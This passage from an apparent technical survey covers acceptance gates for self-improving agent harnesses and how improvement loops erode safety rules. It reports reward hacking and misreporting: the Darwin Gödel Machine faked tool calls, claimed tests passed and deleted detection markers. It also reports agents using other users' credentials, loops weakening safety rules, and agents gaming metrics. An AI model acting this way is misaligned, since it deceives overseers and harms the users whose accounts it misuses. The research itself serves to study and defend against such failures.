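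With many categories, a false alarm becomes almost certain. The table shows how often a gate would reject an edit that changed nothing, if it scored each version once and allowed a given loss per category.

| Allowed loss per category | False alarm in one category | False alarm in at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 99.6% |
| 10 points | 16% | 82% |
| 20 points | 4% | 31% |

These figures assume that every task is equally uncertain. In a real benchmark, an agent solves some tasks every time and others never, so running both versions on the same tasks produces less noise. But a tolerance of 20 points, which avoids most false alarms, still lets through the 10-point loss in category B. The problem is most extreme in a category with only two cases, like the non-recitations in the recitation-checker experiment, where one mistake halves the score.

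It therefore makes sense to protect only a few categories, choose them before the search and give each enough tasks. The gate can also limit its reruns to the tasks whose outcome changed. If an edit changed 10 results out of 100, running both versions five more times on those 10 tasks takes 100 runs, the same as one more full evaluation. If the old version solves a task in all five reruns and the new version in none, the regression is very likely real. If both versions solve it about half the time, the apparent regression was probably noise.

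### Counting gains and losses

Regression rates from different papers may not be comparable, because their denominators can differ. In their survey of self-evolving coding agents, Zhou and colleagues define the acquisition rate as the share of all cases on which the new version does better, and the regression rate as the share on which it does worse. SAGE instead divides regressions by the number of tasks the old version solved. Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting both acquisition and regression rates, because an average can hide that an agent lost old abilities while gaining new ones.

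In the opening example with 100 tasks, the acquisition rate is 7%. The regression rate is 3% by the survey's definition and 5.1% by SAGE's. The definitions differ much more for weak agents. If an agent solves 10 of 100 tasks and an edit breaks four of those 10, the regression rate is 4% by the survey's definition and 40% by SAGE's. SAGE's version is closer to what existing users would notice, since they rely on the tasks that already work. The survey's version is easier to compare with the change in the pass rate, which equals the acquisition rate minus the regression rate.

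### Self-Harness: two totals that may not fall

Not every rule that promises to prevent regressions looks at individual tasks. In Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Harness*, a model improves its own harness. It receives a summary of its failures on one set of tasks, called the held-in split, and proposes several small edits. A second set, the held-out split, stays hidden from the model. With Δ_in and Δ_out as the changes in the number of passes on the two splits, the gate accepts an edit if

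Δ_in ≥ 0, Δ_out ≥ 0 and at least one of them is above 0.

This rule blocks an edit that gains on the failures the model studied and loses on the hidden tasks. But it compares only the two splits' totals, so it would not prevent the trade between categories A and B. If both splits contain the same mix of categories, both totals rise from 59% to 63%, and the rule accepts the edit. Dividing the tasks by category instead would block the edit, but scores for small categories would again be noisy.

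The rule also filters noise poorly. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of tasks in a computer terminal, each version made two attempts at 64 tasks. An edit with no effect has slightly more than an even chance of matching or beating the current harness on each split, so it would pass the rule about 28% of the time. The ordinary gate would accept slightly under half of such edits. When several edits pass in the same round, Self-Harness merges them and adopts the result without checking it first, so edits that work separately may interfere with each other.

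All nine combinations of three models and three benchmarks ended with higher pass rates on both splits. Some gains were far too large to be noise, such as GLM-5's rise from 44.4% to 85.0% on AppWorld, where an agent has to work across several applications. Others were tiny, like GLM-5's rise from 48.5% to 50.0% on the held-out tasks of SWE-bench Verified, which is one more pass in 66 attempts. The absence of any decline is also less impressive because the gate chose edits on that basis. The model never saw the held-out split, but the gate used it to choose edits, so a final check of these harnesses would need a third set of tasks.

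### RRSI: measuring the noise first

Xia, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RRSI*, ran the unchanged harness several times before the search and used the spread of its scores as a noise band δ. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the band was 3 passes in 178 attempts. A candidate with score S must then satisfy

S ≥ S* − δ

where S* is the best score so far. Because this floor never moves down, small losses can't add up over many rounds, as they can when each version only has to come close to the one before it. However, S* is also subject to the optimizer's curse, and one lucky run raises the bar for every later candidate.

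A gain larger than the noise band must also be large enough to justify the extra tokens used. In the coding experiment, a candidate may use 10% more tokens, plus another 25% for each additional pass. A candidate that gained seven passes could therefore use up to 185% more tokens, and the gate accepted one that used 130% more. If a coding candidate's gain is within the noise band, the gain doesn't count, and the candidate can be accepted only if it uses fewer tokens or adds a new kind of component, such as a tool or a memory.

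Before scoring, a critic running on the same model that proposes the edits also rejects any that contain details of the benchmark's tasks. Each candidate may contain only a few separate changes, and this limit falls over time. The table shows results for a harness evolved on 120 legal tasks and then tested on three other benchmarks of professional work.

| Version | Score on the legal tasks | Average on the other benchmarks | Tokens per attempt (millions) |
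|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 89.4 | 39.7 | 1.56 |
| Search without constraints | 92.8 | 40.3 | 3.80 |
| Without the acceptance rules | 91.5 | 41.0 | 3.59 |
| Without the limits on proposals | 90.7 | 41.9 | 2.69 |
| RRSI | 90.5 | 43.6 | 2.42 |

The unconstrained search gained the most on the legal tasks but almost nothing on the other benchmarks, where RRSI gained the most despite gaining the least on the legal tasks. A second full run of RRSI reached nearly the same average on those other benchmarks (43.7). RRSI improved even though it accepted only four of the 32 candidates it evaluated. The comparison removed the acceptance rules as a group, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the noise band.

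The contents of the harnesses help explain the difference. Meta-Harness, the competing method with the highest score on the legal tasks, added a 730-word procedure that restated how the benchmark grades answers. RRSI's four edits made the agent reread the file it had written and look for missing content, which is useful for other kinds of documents too. But RRSI's floor also applies to the total score, so RRSI, like Self-Harness, would accept the opening example.

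### A memory system's scores by question type

Published results rarely include category scores for successive versions of a program. An exception is *Omni-SimpleMem* (Liu, Ling and colleagues, 2026), in which an automated research system changed code, prompts and stored data to improve a conversational agent's memory. The system continued with a change if the total F1 score rose by at least 0.5%. F1 measures the overlap between the words of an answer and those of the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 1.

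The table compares two versions on 199 questions about one long conversation, which the system used for development.

| Question type | Iteration 4b | Iteration 7b |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | 0.466 | 0.440 |
| Several facts combined | 0.389 | 0.404 |
| Time of an event | 0.309 | 0.543 |
| Open-ended | 0.382 | 0.398 |
| No answer available | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Total | 0.543 | 0.583 |

Most of the gain came from questions about time, after the system found that all 4,277 stored memories had the wrong date and corrected nearly all of them. Scores on questions about a single fact fell slightly over the same period, by 0.026, but the total clearly rose. Few developers would reject the change, and the fall may be partly noise. Its cause would still be worth checking, because looking up a single fact is the most basic use of a memory.

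The loss on the last question type is more worrying. These questions are about things that never came up in the conversation, and the correct response is to decline to answer. On the development conversation, the score for this category reached 1.000 at the second iteration and stayed there, so the category appeared solved. On the full benchmark, the score was 0.835 with GPT-4o. With three of the five language models tested, the new system did worse on these questions than SimpleMem, the program it started from. With GPT-4o-mini, the score fell from 0.891 to 0.779, although the total rose from 0.404 to 0.519.

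A system that tries harder to answer will find more correct answers but also make up more when there is nothing to find. For a personal assistant, an invented memory may do more harm than a missing one. F1 weights both errors equally, so a developer who weights them differently would need a separate limit for unanswerable questions. The developer should test that limit on more than one conversation, since the score on the development data was perfect.

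### Keeping a weaker version as a parent

A strict gate rejects edits that lower the score now, even though some may lead to better versions later. In the Berkeley experiments, early versions of the zigzag placement sometimes made the load balance worse before later versions improved it.

Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, measured how well a coding agent's score predicts the quality of its descendants. They studied agents that edit their own code, including Robeyns and colleagues' agent and the Darwin Gödel Machine, which both favour high-scoring agents as parents. After each search, they compared the measure that guided it with the score of each agent's best descendant. For these two systems, the correlations were 0.44 and 0.29 on 60 software bugs, and 0.27 and 0.38 on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises. A parent's score therefore accounted for at most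 a fifth of the variation in its best descendant's score.

Some of this weakness comes from noise in the scores, which lowers any correlation. The researchers' remedy helps with both problems, because it pools the results of an agent and all its descendants:

estimate = passes in the whole family / attempts in the whole family

Suppose agent A passes 12 of 20 tasks and its descendants pass 20 of 40, while agent B passes 10 of 20 and its descendants pass 28 of 40. A has the better score, but B and its descendants have together passed 38 of 60 tasks, compared with 32 for A and its descendants, so the search will more often choose B as the next parent. In the experiments, this pooled estimate had correlations of 0.78 and 0.63 with the best descendant's score. The researchers left out the branch containing the best descendant so that its results wouldn't count on both sides of the comparison.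 The estimate still has an advantage because it can use results from other descendants, which didn't exist when the parent was new.

The search guided by this estimate found an agent that solved 56.7% of the 60 bugs. That is two more bugs than the Darwin Gödel Machine solved (53.3%) and four more than Robeyns and colleagues' agent (50.0%), whose run ended early with repeated errors. The difference in processor time is clearer, with the new method using 517 hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine 1,231.

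*EvoSkill v2* (2026) accepts the edits to its skill documents in every round. The paper reports that, in one group of runs, each rejection by SkillOpt and a similar method was decided by a difference of two tasks or fewer. More tasks than that changed their outcome between attempts anyway, so a rerun could have reversed any of these rejections. EvoSkill v2 therefore keeps all earlier versions and results, and the model can undo an edit after the results show what it made worse. In four of six runs, the last version also had the best validation score or tied for it. In the other two, choosing the version with the best validation score would have given 15 fewer passes out of 312 on held-out tasks in one run and one more pass in the other.

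This conflicts with SAGE's premise that an accepted edit is permanent. If the loop keeps old versions, a bad edit does less harm, but undoing it may not repair all the damage. Zhou and colleagues cite a study in which removing harmful skills recovered only part of the lost performance, because later skills had inherited their errors. If people use the agent while it is improving, they encounter the regression before the loop corrects it.

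Developers can avoid much of this conflict by applying a stricter rule to releases than to the search. The search can keep a version with some regressions as a possible parent, but a version must pass paired tests and category limits before it goes to users. The Huxley-Gödel Machine similarly chooses parents by their whole family's results but selects the final agent by its own test results.

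## Safeguards the score does not measure: experiments with self-editing agents

Some instructions in an agent's harness are meant to prevent harm and may not raise its benchmark score. For example, a rule that makes the agent check whose account it is using takes time on every task and helps only when something has gone wrong. An improvement loop that can edit the harness can delete such a rule, and a gate based only on the number of solved tasks will not block the deletion unless that number falls.

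### Missing markers in the Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, provides an early case. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked it to fix one of its own faults. The underlying model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote out a tool call and its result as plain text without running the tool, so it could report that all tests had passed when it had run none. Sakana AI's own account of the project, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, adds that the agent later mistook these fake logs for real ones.

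To detect fake tool calls, the researchers had the agent's code add markers to the log at every real tool call. If the markers turned up in the model's own text, the model was imitating the log. Each version of the agent ran on three SWE-bench tasks and could score up to 2 points, one for avoiding fake calls and one for using real tools throughout.

Over 150 iterations, the best version that did not game the score reached 1.67. Another version reached a perfect 2.0 after two edits because it had stopped writing the markers, despite instructions not to change them. The model could still invent tool results, but its imitations of the log no longer contained markers for the detector to find.

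Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking functions from the agent, and they report that such hacks were more frequent when the functions were not hidden. Hiding them was not enough, because they relied on logging code that the agent could edit. The researchers caught the hack by reading the record of code changes. They suggest exploring a system in which a part the agent can't modify is able to evaluate and halt the rest.

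### Four overlapping rules

In that run, deleting the markers raised the score directly. *Masked Erosion* (Liu and Long, 2026) studies a less conspicuous loss, in which a safety rule disappears from the harness and nothing bad happens at first.

The main experiments use AppWorld's simulated apps. The agent works for one user, the requester, and has notes with login details for several apps. Some tasks include a trap, in which the note for the required app contains another user's working password. The agent doesn't need this password because it can look up the requester's own. A program checks the agent's calls and the other user's account for misuse.

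Task success doesn't measure this harm. *Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026) reports 29 runs in the same setting that passed the official check while the agent was using another user's login. In one, the agent bought the requested earbuds with the other user's saved card and passed all nine tests.

The harness in *Masked Erosion* has four rules against misuse:

- **Owner label.** Each note starts with the name of the user it belongs to.
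- **Credential check.** The agent looks up the requester's own password and uses a noted one only if the two match.
- **Account check.** After logging in, the agent checks that the account is the requester's.
- **General rule.** The agent uses only the requester's credentials and never acts on another person's account.

So and colleagues measured misuse for all 16 combinations of these rules. The table shows seven of those combinations under DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which ran most of the loops, and under the weaker Qwen3-30B.

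| Rules in the harness | Misuse, DeepSeek | Misuse, Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0% | 0% |
| Owner label only | 0% | 13.3% |
| Credential check only | 0.8% | 60.0% |
| General rule only | 16.7% | 46.7% |
| Account check only | 41.7% | 40.0% |
| Account check and general rule | 5.8% | 33.3% |
| None | 69.2% | 60.0% |

A harness counts as protected if the agent misuses credentials in at most 5% of runs on trap tasks. A deletion is masked if the harness is protected both before and after it, because the remaining rules still prevent the harm. What the harness loses is margin, the smallest number of further deletions that would expose the harm. For a set of rules T with misuse rate h(T), the margin is

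m(T) = min { number of rules in T but not in T′ : T′ ⊆ T and h(T′) > 0.05 }

With DeepSeek, the full harness has a margin of 2. It stays protected when any single rule is removed, but removing both the owner label and the credential check raises misuse to 5.8%. This is so close to the limit that the margin could equally be 3, and the audit inflates the figure by counting the account check as a use of the wrong login. With Qwen3-30B, the same harness has a margin of only 1, because removing the owner label alone raises misuse to 36.7%.

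A gate that tests for misuse before accepting an edit will rarely catch a masked deletion. After such a deletion, the new version misuses credentials in at most 5% of runs, so a check on k trap tasks finds new misuse with a probability of at most 1 − 0.95ᵏ, or 19% for four tasks. Masked deletions actually added new misuse in only 1.6% of runs, so the chance with four tasks was about 6%. Deletions that left the harness unprotected added new misuse in 42.2% of runs.

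The second environment, OpsSim, simulates an operations service in which the agent clears outdated cache entries and locks. The environment's notes include a suggested shortcut that would also delete an entry still in use. Here the four rules are to stay within the scope of the request, ask the owner before deleting, avoid unnecessary admin rights and do a trial run before broad deletions.

Across both environments, So and colleagues ran 411 loops under ten gate rules. In 393 of them, every proposed edit deleted one randomly chosen safety rule, to test whether the gate would stop it. A typical loop had eight rounds. In each round, the gate compared the old and new harness on the same 40 tasks, about four of which contained a trap.

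### Losing rules by chance

In AppWorld, the rules together lowered DeepSeek's success rate by about 12 percentage points on one set of ordinary tasks and did not lower it on another. Deleting any single rule had no effect distinguishable from noise.

The simplest gate accepts any harness that solves more tasks in the batch than the current one. It accepted 48% of the proposed deletions. At that rate, eight such proposals would remove about four rules, the full set. Five of the six harnesses ended up unprotected, and four of those had no rules left. The final harnesses also solved fewer new ordinary tasks than the original, 35.8% on average compared with 40.0%.

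The gate accepted most of these edits by chance. The researchers estimate that it would accept about 36% of edits that change nothing. Those edits are harmless, but a deleted rule is lost for good because no later proposal in these loops restores it.

The paired test, which SAGE also uses, accepted only 4% of the deletions and left all six harnesses protected. It did so by rejecting almost every edit. It would accept an edit with a real gain of 7.5 points only 8% of the time, compared with 96% for the simple gate. The test also only slows the loss of protection. In projections by So and colleagues, 19% of loops would be unprotected after 64 rounds and 77% after 200.

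### Deleting a rule for a real gain

If a safety rule really lowers task success, deleting it brings a real gain, and the paired test should accept the deletion.

This happened in OpsSim when the agent had only three steps per task. Asking the owner or doing a trial run uses a step, so the rules left too few steps for the work. DeepSeek solved every ordinary task without the rules, but 30% with all four. The table shows how many harnesses became unprotected under each gate.

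| Setting | Success lost to the rules | Simple gate | Paired test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four steps, DeepSeek | 0 points | 5 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Three steps, DeepSeek | 70 points | 11 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Three steps, GPT-6 Luna | 93 points | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| Three steps, GPT-6.1 Sol | 90 points | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Three steps, Qwen3-30B | 100 points | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

For DeepSeek, Luna and Sol, the instruction to ask the owner was the only rule sufficient on its own. Proposals to delete this instruction from the full harness passed the paired test in 15 of 20 cases.

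A more accurate measurement can make this worse. So and colleagues gave the agent four steps, so that following the rules carried no penalty, and then made the owner fail to answer on some tasks. This added an adjustable penalty for following the ask-first rule. They ran the paired test with batches of different sizes and counted how many harnesses became unprotected.

| Success lost to the ask-first rule | 20 tasks | 40 tasks | 120 tasks |
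|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | – | 0 of 6 | – |
| 3.3 points | – | 0 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| 8.3 points | – | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| 15 points | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 | – |
| 31.7 points | – | 4 of 6 | – |

When the rule lowered the score by 15 points, all six harnesses kept it with 20-task batches and all six lost it with 40-task batches. The difference comes from the paired test, in which an edit without regressions needs five wins to pass. Deleting the rule fixes the tasks on which the owner stays silent and breaks none. If each task has a 15% chance of being a win, a batch of 20 contains three wins on average and reaches five about 17% of the time, while a batch of 40 contains six on average and reaches five about 74% of the time.

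So the rule was kept with the small batch only because the results were too noisy to show how much it lowered task success. The larger batch measured that effect correctly, and the gate decided against the rule. Developers normally enlarge a benchmark to make their decisions more reliable. Doing so here made the decisions more reliable for task success, but the gate did not measure whether the rule served its purpose.

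The results for batches of 120 tasks are less certain because OpsSim had only 60 tasks to draw from, so these batches contained many repeats. Counting each task once would have reversed four of the ten acceptances. The comparison between batches of 20 and 40 tasks doesn't have this problem.

So and colleagues had predicted the effect of batch size before running these loops, but their other predictions did less well. Of the 177 predictions they registered, 113 held, 49 failed, 9 held in part and 6 could not be scored. Seven of the 14 tests behind the main claims held. In the other seven, three effects went in the predicted direction but were too small, two were larger than predicted, and two gates that check for harm protected less than predicted. The comparison of gates is still convincing. However, the researchers proposed that rules disappear by chance in AppWorld only after an earlier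 prediction of real gains had failed, so that explanation needs a test on new data.

### A harness that was safe under one model

One gate in AppWorld also measured harm, rejecting any edit that caused new misuse on the trap tasks in its batch. It detected new misuse in 14 of 18 deletions that left the harness unprotected, but in only 2 of 29 masked deletions. Replacing the hard condition with a misuse penalty subtracted from the score didn't help either. With no new misuse in the batch, there was nothing to subtract, and the acceptance rate for masked deletions stayed at 56–57% whatever the size of the penalty.

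In one loop, this gate accepted the deletion of three rules, leaving only the credential check. With DeepSeek, the final harness misused credentials in 2.5% of runs, so it still counted as protected. When So and colleagues then ran it with Qwen3-30B, misuse rose to 57.5%. The original harness had caused no misuse with either model.

A rule that looks redundant with one model may be necessary with another. DeepSeek follows the credential check, but Qwen3-30B behaves about as badly with that rule alone as with no rules. Qwen3-30B's behavior depends mainly on the owner label. With this model, final harnesses that had kept the label and at least one other rule led to misuse in 2 of 200 runs, compared with 89 of 200 for those without the label.

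However, Qwen3-30B solves only about 5% of ordinary AppWorld tasks, so few developers would give it this job. With GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, which can do the tasks, the harness with only the credential check caused misuse in at most 5% of runs. The danger is greatest if an operator sends some requests to a cheaper model and assumes the harness is still safe.

### When the agent chooses its own edits

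Forced deletions show how a gate responds to a deletion, but not how often a real loop would propose one. In 18 other loops, So and colleagues let DeepSeek rewrite the harness freely, with instructions to make it cheaper to run.

DeepSeek rarely deleted a whole rule. It usually weakened the check inside it, for example by requiring the account check only when it was unclear who owned a note. The gates in these loops and in a related set accepted ten edits to safety text, seven of which relaxed a check. All ten edits together raised success on new tasks by an average of 7.5 points, so the gain was probably real.

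The researchers also made three runs with GEPA, an existing prompt optimizer, and scored only task success. All three final harnesses kept the credential rules word for word, but in two of them the notes had become instructions to log in with the stored passwords. With DeepSeek, the rules still prevented misuse. With Qwen3-30B, the two harnesses misused credentials in 2 of 40 and 5 of 40 runs, compared with 0 of 80 for the original. These cases are few and come from at most four tasks, but they show why checking that the safety rules are still present isn't enough.

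A language model that reviewed GEPA's edits for weakened rules would not have helped. It flagged 17 rewrites, but 13 of them had replaced a check with a stricter one, and it did not flag the change to the notes.

New instructions can also be dangerous only in combination. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt edit that adds Bob to a group of authorised users and a memory edit that gives this group access to a bank account. Each edit is safe alone, but together they let Bob into the account. The researchers tested pairs of edits that were safe and useful separately and found 43 pairs that caused a safety violation together. In another 18 cases, the violation needed three edits, and every pair among them was safe. The share of eligible pairs that caused a violation ranged from 1.5% on one benchmark to 18% on another, where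 only 11 pairs were eligible. A gate that tests each edit only against the original harness would miss all of these failures.

Many safety rules may also be unnecessary for strong models. When So and colleagues removed a simulated shop assistant's instruction to ask for confirmation, DeepSeek still asked before all 136 changes it made. Losing such a rule does no harm until someone switches to a model that doesn't ask unless told to.

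### Uneditable text and tests with one rule removed

The simplest remedy is to make the safety text uneditable. In four of the free-edit loops, the system restored this text before every evaluation. The final harnesses solved 72.5% of new ordinary tasks, more than the harnesses from any other group of free-edit loops, and their misuse rate was 0% under DeepSeek and 1.9% under Qwen3-30B. In these loops, at least, protecting the safety text did not prevent large improvements elsewhere in the harness.

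Rules that the loops can't edit still lower performance on ordinary tasks, though. In the three-step version of OpsSim, So and colleagues locked only the ask-first rule. All six harnesses stayed protected, and the loops deleted the surrounding rules that lowered performance. The final harnesses solved 94.6% of ordinary tasks, compared with 100% under the simple gate.

The developer also has to know which text matters for safety, and text outside the locked part can undermine the locked part. One of the four AppWorld harnesses gained a tip against spending steps on "extra profile/account checks", which discourages the account check without changing the text of the check itself.

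A system can automatically find some of the protective parts in ordinary program code. In *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026) had language models revise programs repeatedly. When they added a gate that scans the code for known vulnerability patterns, the share of programs with hidden security losses rose from 12.5% to 20.8%, because a deleted validation function leaves no pattern for the scanner to find. Their full system identifies such functions by their names and position between user input and sensitive operations, and rejects edits that remove them. This lowered the share to 2.1%, although the system also limited the size of edits and gave the model lessons from rejected attempts.

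The other remedy in *Masked Erosion* is a gate that measures margin more directly. When an edit to the safety text raises the score, the gate removes the remaining rules one at a time and tests each reduced harness on 30 trap tasks. It accepts the edit only if every reduced harness is still protected. The table compares this gate with the others, using six AppWorld loops with forced deletions for each.

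| Gate | Unprotected | Average margin | Misuse under Qwen3-30B | Ordinary tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any higher score | 5 of 6 | 0.33 | 48% | 36% |
| Higher score, no new misuse in the batch | 1 of 6 | 0.83 | 40% | 41% |
| Higher score, 120 runs on trap tasks | 0 of 6 | 1.17 | 21% | 44% |
| Higher score, tests with one rule removed | 0 of 6 | 1.33 | 4% | 37% |
| Paired test | 0 of 6 | 1.83 | 0.4% | 39% |

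A large audit of the new harness kept it protected under DeepSeek, but five of the six final harnesses had a margin of only 1. The tests with one rule removed preserved more rules for a similar amount of computing, about 1,200 extra runs across the six loops. In principle, these tests should have kept every margin at 2, but each used only 30 tasks, so a reduced harness with a true misuse rate of 10% still passes 18% of the time.

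The paired test did best in this table and needed no extra runs, but it had failed in OpsSim, where the rules reduced performance on ordinary tasks. There, the tests with one rule removed kept all six harnesses protected by retaining three rules, but the final harnesses solved only 65% of ordinary tasks instead of 100%. Locking only the most important rule reduced ordinary performance much less, but it gave up the redundancy that the tests with one rule removed had preserved.

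Removing whole rules also doesn't reveal whether their wording has become weaker. The credential check became weaker in all three free-edit loops with this gate.

So and colleagues recommend re-auditing the harness whenever the model changes. If a developer knows which other model will use the harness, the gate can run its tests on that model during the search. When the researchers did this with Qwen3-30B, the gate accepted none of the proposed deletions, and the final harnesses caused no misuse under either model.

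## Code-quality metrics: shown to the agent or added to its score

A benchmark that counts only passed tests doesn't reward an agent for writing maintainable code or keeping a safety rule. Developers can measure code quality with a supporting metric, but they have to decide whether to add it to the agent's score, enforce it as a limit or only show it to the agent.

### Programs that agents keep extending

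*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens to code when the prompt doesn't ask for quality. The benchmark has 36 programming problems, each with three to eight stages, for 196 stages in total. At every stage, the agent receives a new specification and extends its own earlier program. It never sees the tests, and the standard prompt asks only for a program that meets the specification.

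One of their two quality measures builds on cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function. This equals the number of branches plus one, and each `if`, loop, `and` or `or` counts as a branch. The following function has three branches, so its complexity is 4:

```python
def shipping(weight, express, member):
    price = 5
    if weight > 10:
        price += 4
    if express and not member:
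        price += 8
    return price
```

Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions with a complexity above 10:

mass of a function = complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions

Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 16 and 100 lines, and four functions with a complexity of 3 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 160 and the small ones have a combined mass of 60, so erosion is 160/220, or about 0.73. The other measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicates or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code.

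Erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one program written by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight stages, and its complexity rose from 13 to 92. The agent had written a nearly identical pair of branches for each of seven command-line options when one shared helper function would have been enough.

The agents' programs had an average erosion of 0.68, compared with 0.34 for 473 open-source Python repositories. This comparison is rough because the agents wrote small tools from scratch. However, *Beyond Isolated Tasks* reports a similar difference on 963 successive changes to six Python repositories, where agents that passed the tests still added more complexity than human developers.

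Prompting GPT-5.5 to avoid bad habits such as heavy nesting and oversized functions lowered its erosion from 0.49 to 0.21. But the share of stages at which its program passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. In most cases, such prompts improved the first version of a program but did not slow the later decline.

It is less clear how much erosion matters. Its correlation was −0.02 with the pass rate at the next stage and 0.17 with the cost of that stage. The number of lines correlated much more strongly with cost (0.50). Erosion is therefore also a proxy, and so far a weak one, for how hard a program is to extend.

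### Messages about complexity and untested lines

Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026), in *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, tested whether agents write better-structured code if they see measurements while they work. After every turn in which an agent changes code, a tool measures the changed functions and adds a short message to the agent's context. The experiment compared five conditions:

- **No message.**
- **Reminder.** The agent reads general advice on readable and testable code, without any measurements.
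- **Complexity.** The message adds a list of changed functions with a complexity above 6.
- **Coverage.** The message adds a list of changed functions with new or edited lines that the agent's own tests never run.
- **Both lists.**

All the messages contain the same advice to put correctness first and avoid creating pointless one-line functions. The researchers needed the reminder condition to separate the effect of the measurements from that of being nudged after every turn.

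The experiments tested four models on three benchmarks: Commit0, where agents rebuild 25 Python libraries from their specifications; 35 of the SlopCodeBench problems; and SWE-EVO, where agents update an existing project to its next release. The table shows erosion on SlopCodeBench, and its last three columns give the change relative to the reminder.

| Model | Erosion with reminder | Reminder compared with no message | Complexity | Coverage | Both |
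|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.430 | −0.202 | −0.428 | +0.067 | −0.433 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.530 | −0.180 | −0.529 | +0.056 | −0.504 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.046 | −0.383 | −0.045 | +0.014 | −0.045 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.696 | −0.133 | −0.692 | +0.108 | −0.687 |

Complexity messages removed nearly all the erosion that remained under the reminder, although for Haiku the reminder alone accounted for about nine tenths of the total reduction. On Commit0, complexity messages lowered erosion by 0.070 to 0.266. On SWE-EVO, the effect was tiny, and it was clear for only two models, because most of the code in that benchmark came from the original project.

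Coverage messages got agents to test more of their code, but they raised erosion for three of the four models on SlopCodeBench and had no detectable effect on correctness. Rerunning the agent's tests to measure coverage on this benchmark took an extra 33–44% of the model's own running time. The text of the messages added at most about 1% to the tokens.

Complexity messages had no detectable effect on the share of hidden tests passed either. The average change across models was +0.3 percentage points on SlopCodeBench (95% interval −1.2 to +1.8) and +1.0 on Commit0 (−2.0 to +4.0). The results for individual models are much less precise.

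The evidence is less reassuring for the two lists together. Sending both changed the SlopCodeBench result by −1.7 points (−3.6 to +0.1), and the loss became statistically significant when the researchers filled in missing runs with zeros or another unfavourable value. A developer who wants lower complexity should therefore probably send only the complexity list.

### Splitting functions without simplifying them

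An agent can meet a complexity limit without making the program simpler. In the example with an erosion of 0.73, the large function has 15 branches. If the agent splits it into two functions with eight and seven branches, their complexities are 9 and 8, and erosion falls to zero even though the program still has all 15 branches.

Chapados and colleagues checked for this by recalculating erosion as if every function called from only one place were written inside its caller. They also counted all the branches in each program. The table compares complexity messages with the reminder.

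| Benchmark | Model | Change in erosion | Change after undoing splits | Total branches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0 | DeepSeek | −0.134 | −0.023 | +1% |
| Commit0 | GLM | −0.124 | −0.029 | 0% |
| Commit0 | Haiku | −0.065 | −0.011 | +4% |
| Commit0 | Luna | −0.268 | −0.075 | −16% |
| SlopCodeBench | DeepSeek | −0.424 | −0.044 | −16% |
| SlopCodeBench | GLM | −0.527 | −0.076 | −16% |
| SlopCodeBench | Haiku | −0.043 | −0.029 | −4% |
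| SlopCodeBench | Luna | −0.692 | −0.063 | −14% |

Most of the improvement disappears in this check, so the agents met the limit mainly by splitting functions. On Commit0, only Luna's programs had clearly fewer branches. On SlopCodeBench, three models also removed about 15% of the branches.

Splitting a function can be a legitimate improvement rather than gaming. Programmers do it to make code easier to read and test, and the reminder includes advice to move separate responsibilities into well-named helper functions. The researchers read the code behind the 20 largest reductions from DeepSeek and GLM and judged that 17 came from dividing the code into sensible, testable parts. The check also undoes good splits, including those by the libraries' original authors, so it probably understates the improvement.

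Measures that the agents never saw partly support the result. On SlopCodeBench, complexity messages also lowered verbosity for DeepSeek, GLM and Luna, and the hidden tests covered more of these models' code. On Commit0, the messages had no detectable effect on how much code the hidden tests covered.

The most relevant test is whether cleaner code makes later changes easier. SlopCodeBench tests a version of this by making each agent build on its own earlier code. Complexity messages kept erosion at or below 0.022 at every stage, yet the final programs passed no more hidden tests. Chapados and colleagues suggest that these programs are too small for good structure to help. That is plausible, but nobody has yet shown the benefit on larger programs.

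### A perfect score for returning everything

The agents in this experiment received no reward for low complexity. Jarmak describes a metric that was rewarded in CodeProbe, a tool for evaluating coding agents. Some of its tasks ask an agent to find the relevant files in a repository, and for one day the scorer could reward recall, the share of relevant files that the agent returned. Jarmak withdrew the reward after noticing that an agent could earn a perfect score by returning the entire repository.

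The replacement was F1, which also takes account of precision, the share of returned files that are relevant. With precision P and recall R, the general formula is

F_β = (1 + β²)PR / (β²P + R)

F1 sets β to 1. A larger β gives recall more weight relative to precision. The table applies the formula to a repository with 1,000 files, of which 10 are relevant.

| Files returned | Recall | Precision | F0.5 | F1 | F2 |
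|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| 12, of which 8 are relevant | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| 5, all relevant | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

Recall ranks the useless answer first, and all three F-scores rank it last. F0.5 gives the higher score to the cautious agent that returns five safe files and misses the other five, while F1 and F2 give it to the agent that finds eight. *CodeGrep* (2026) trains a search agent with F0.5, and *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) rewards file search by F2. The better choice depends on whether missing a file or returning an irrelevant one does more damage to the agent's later work.

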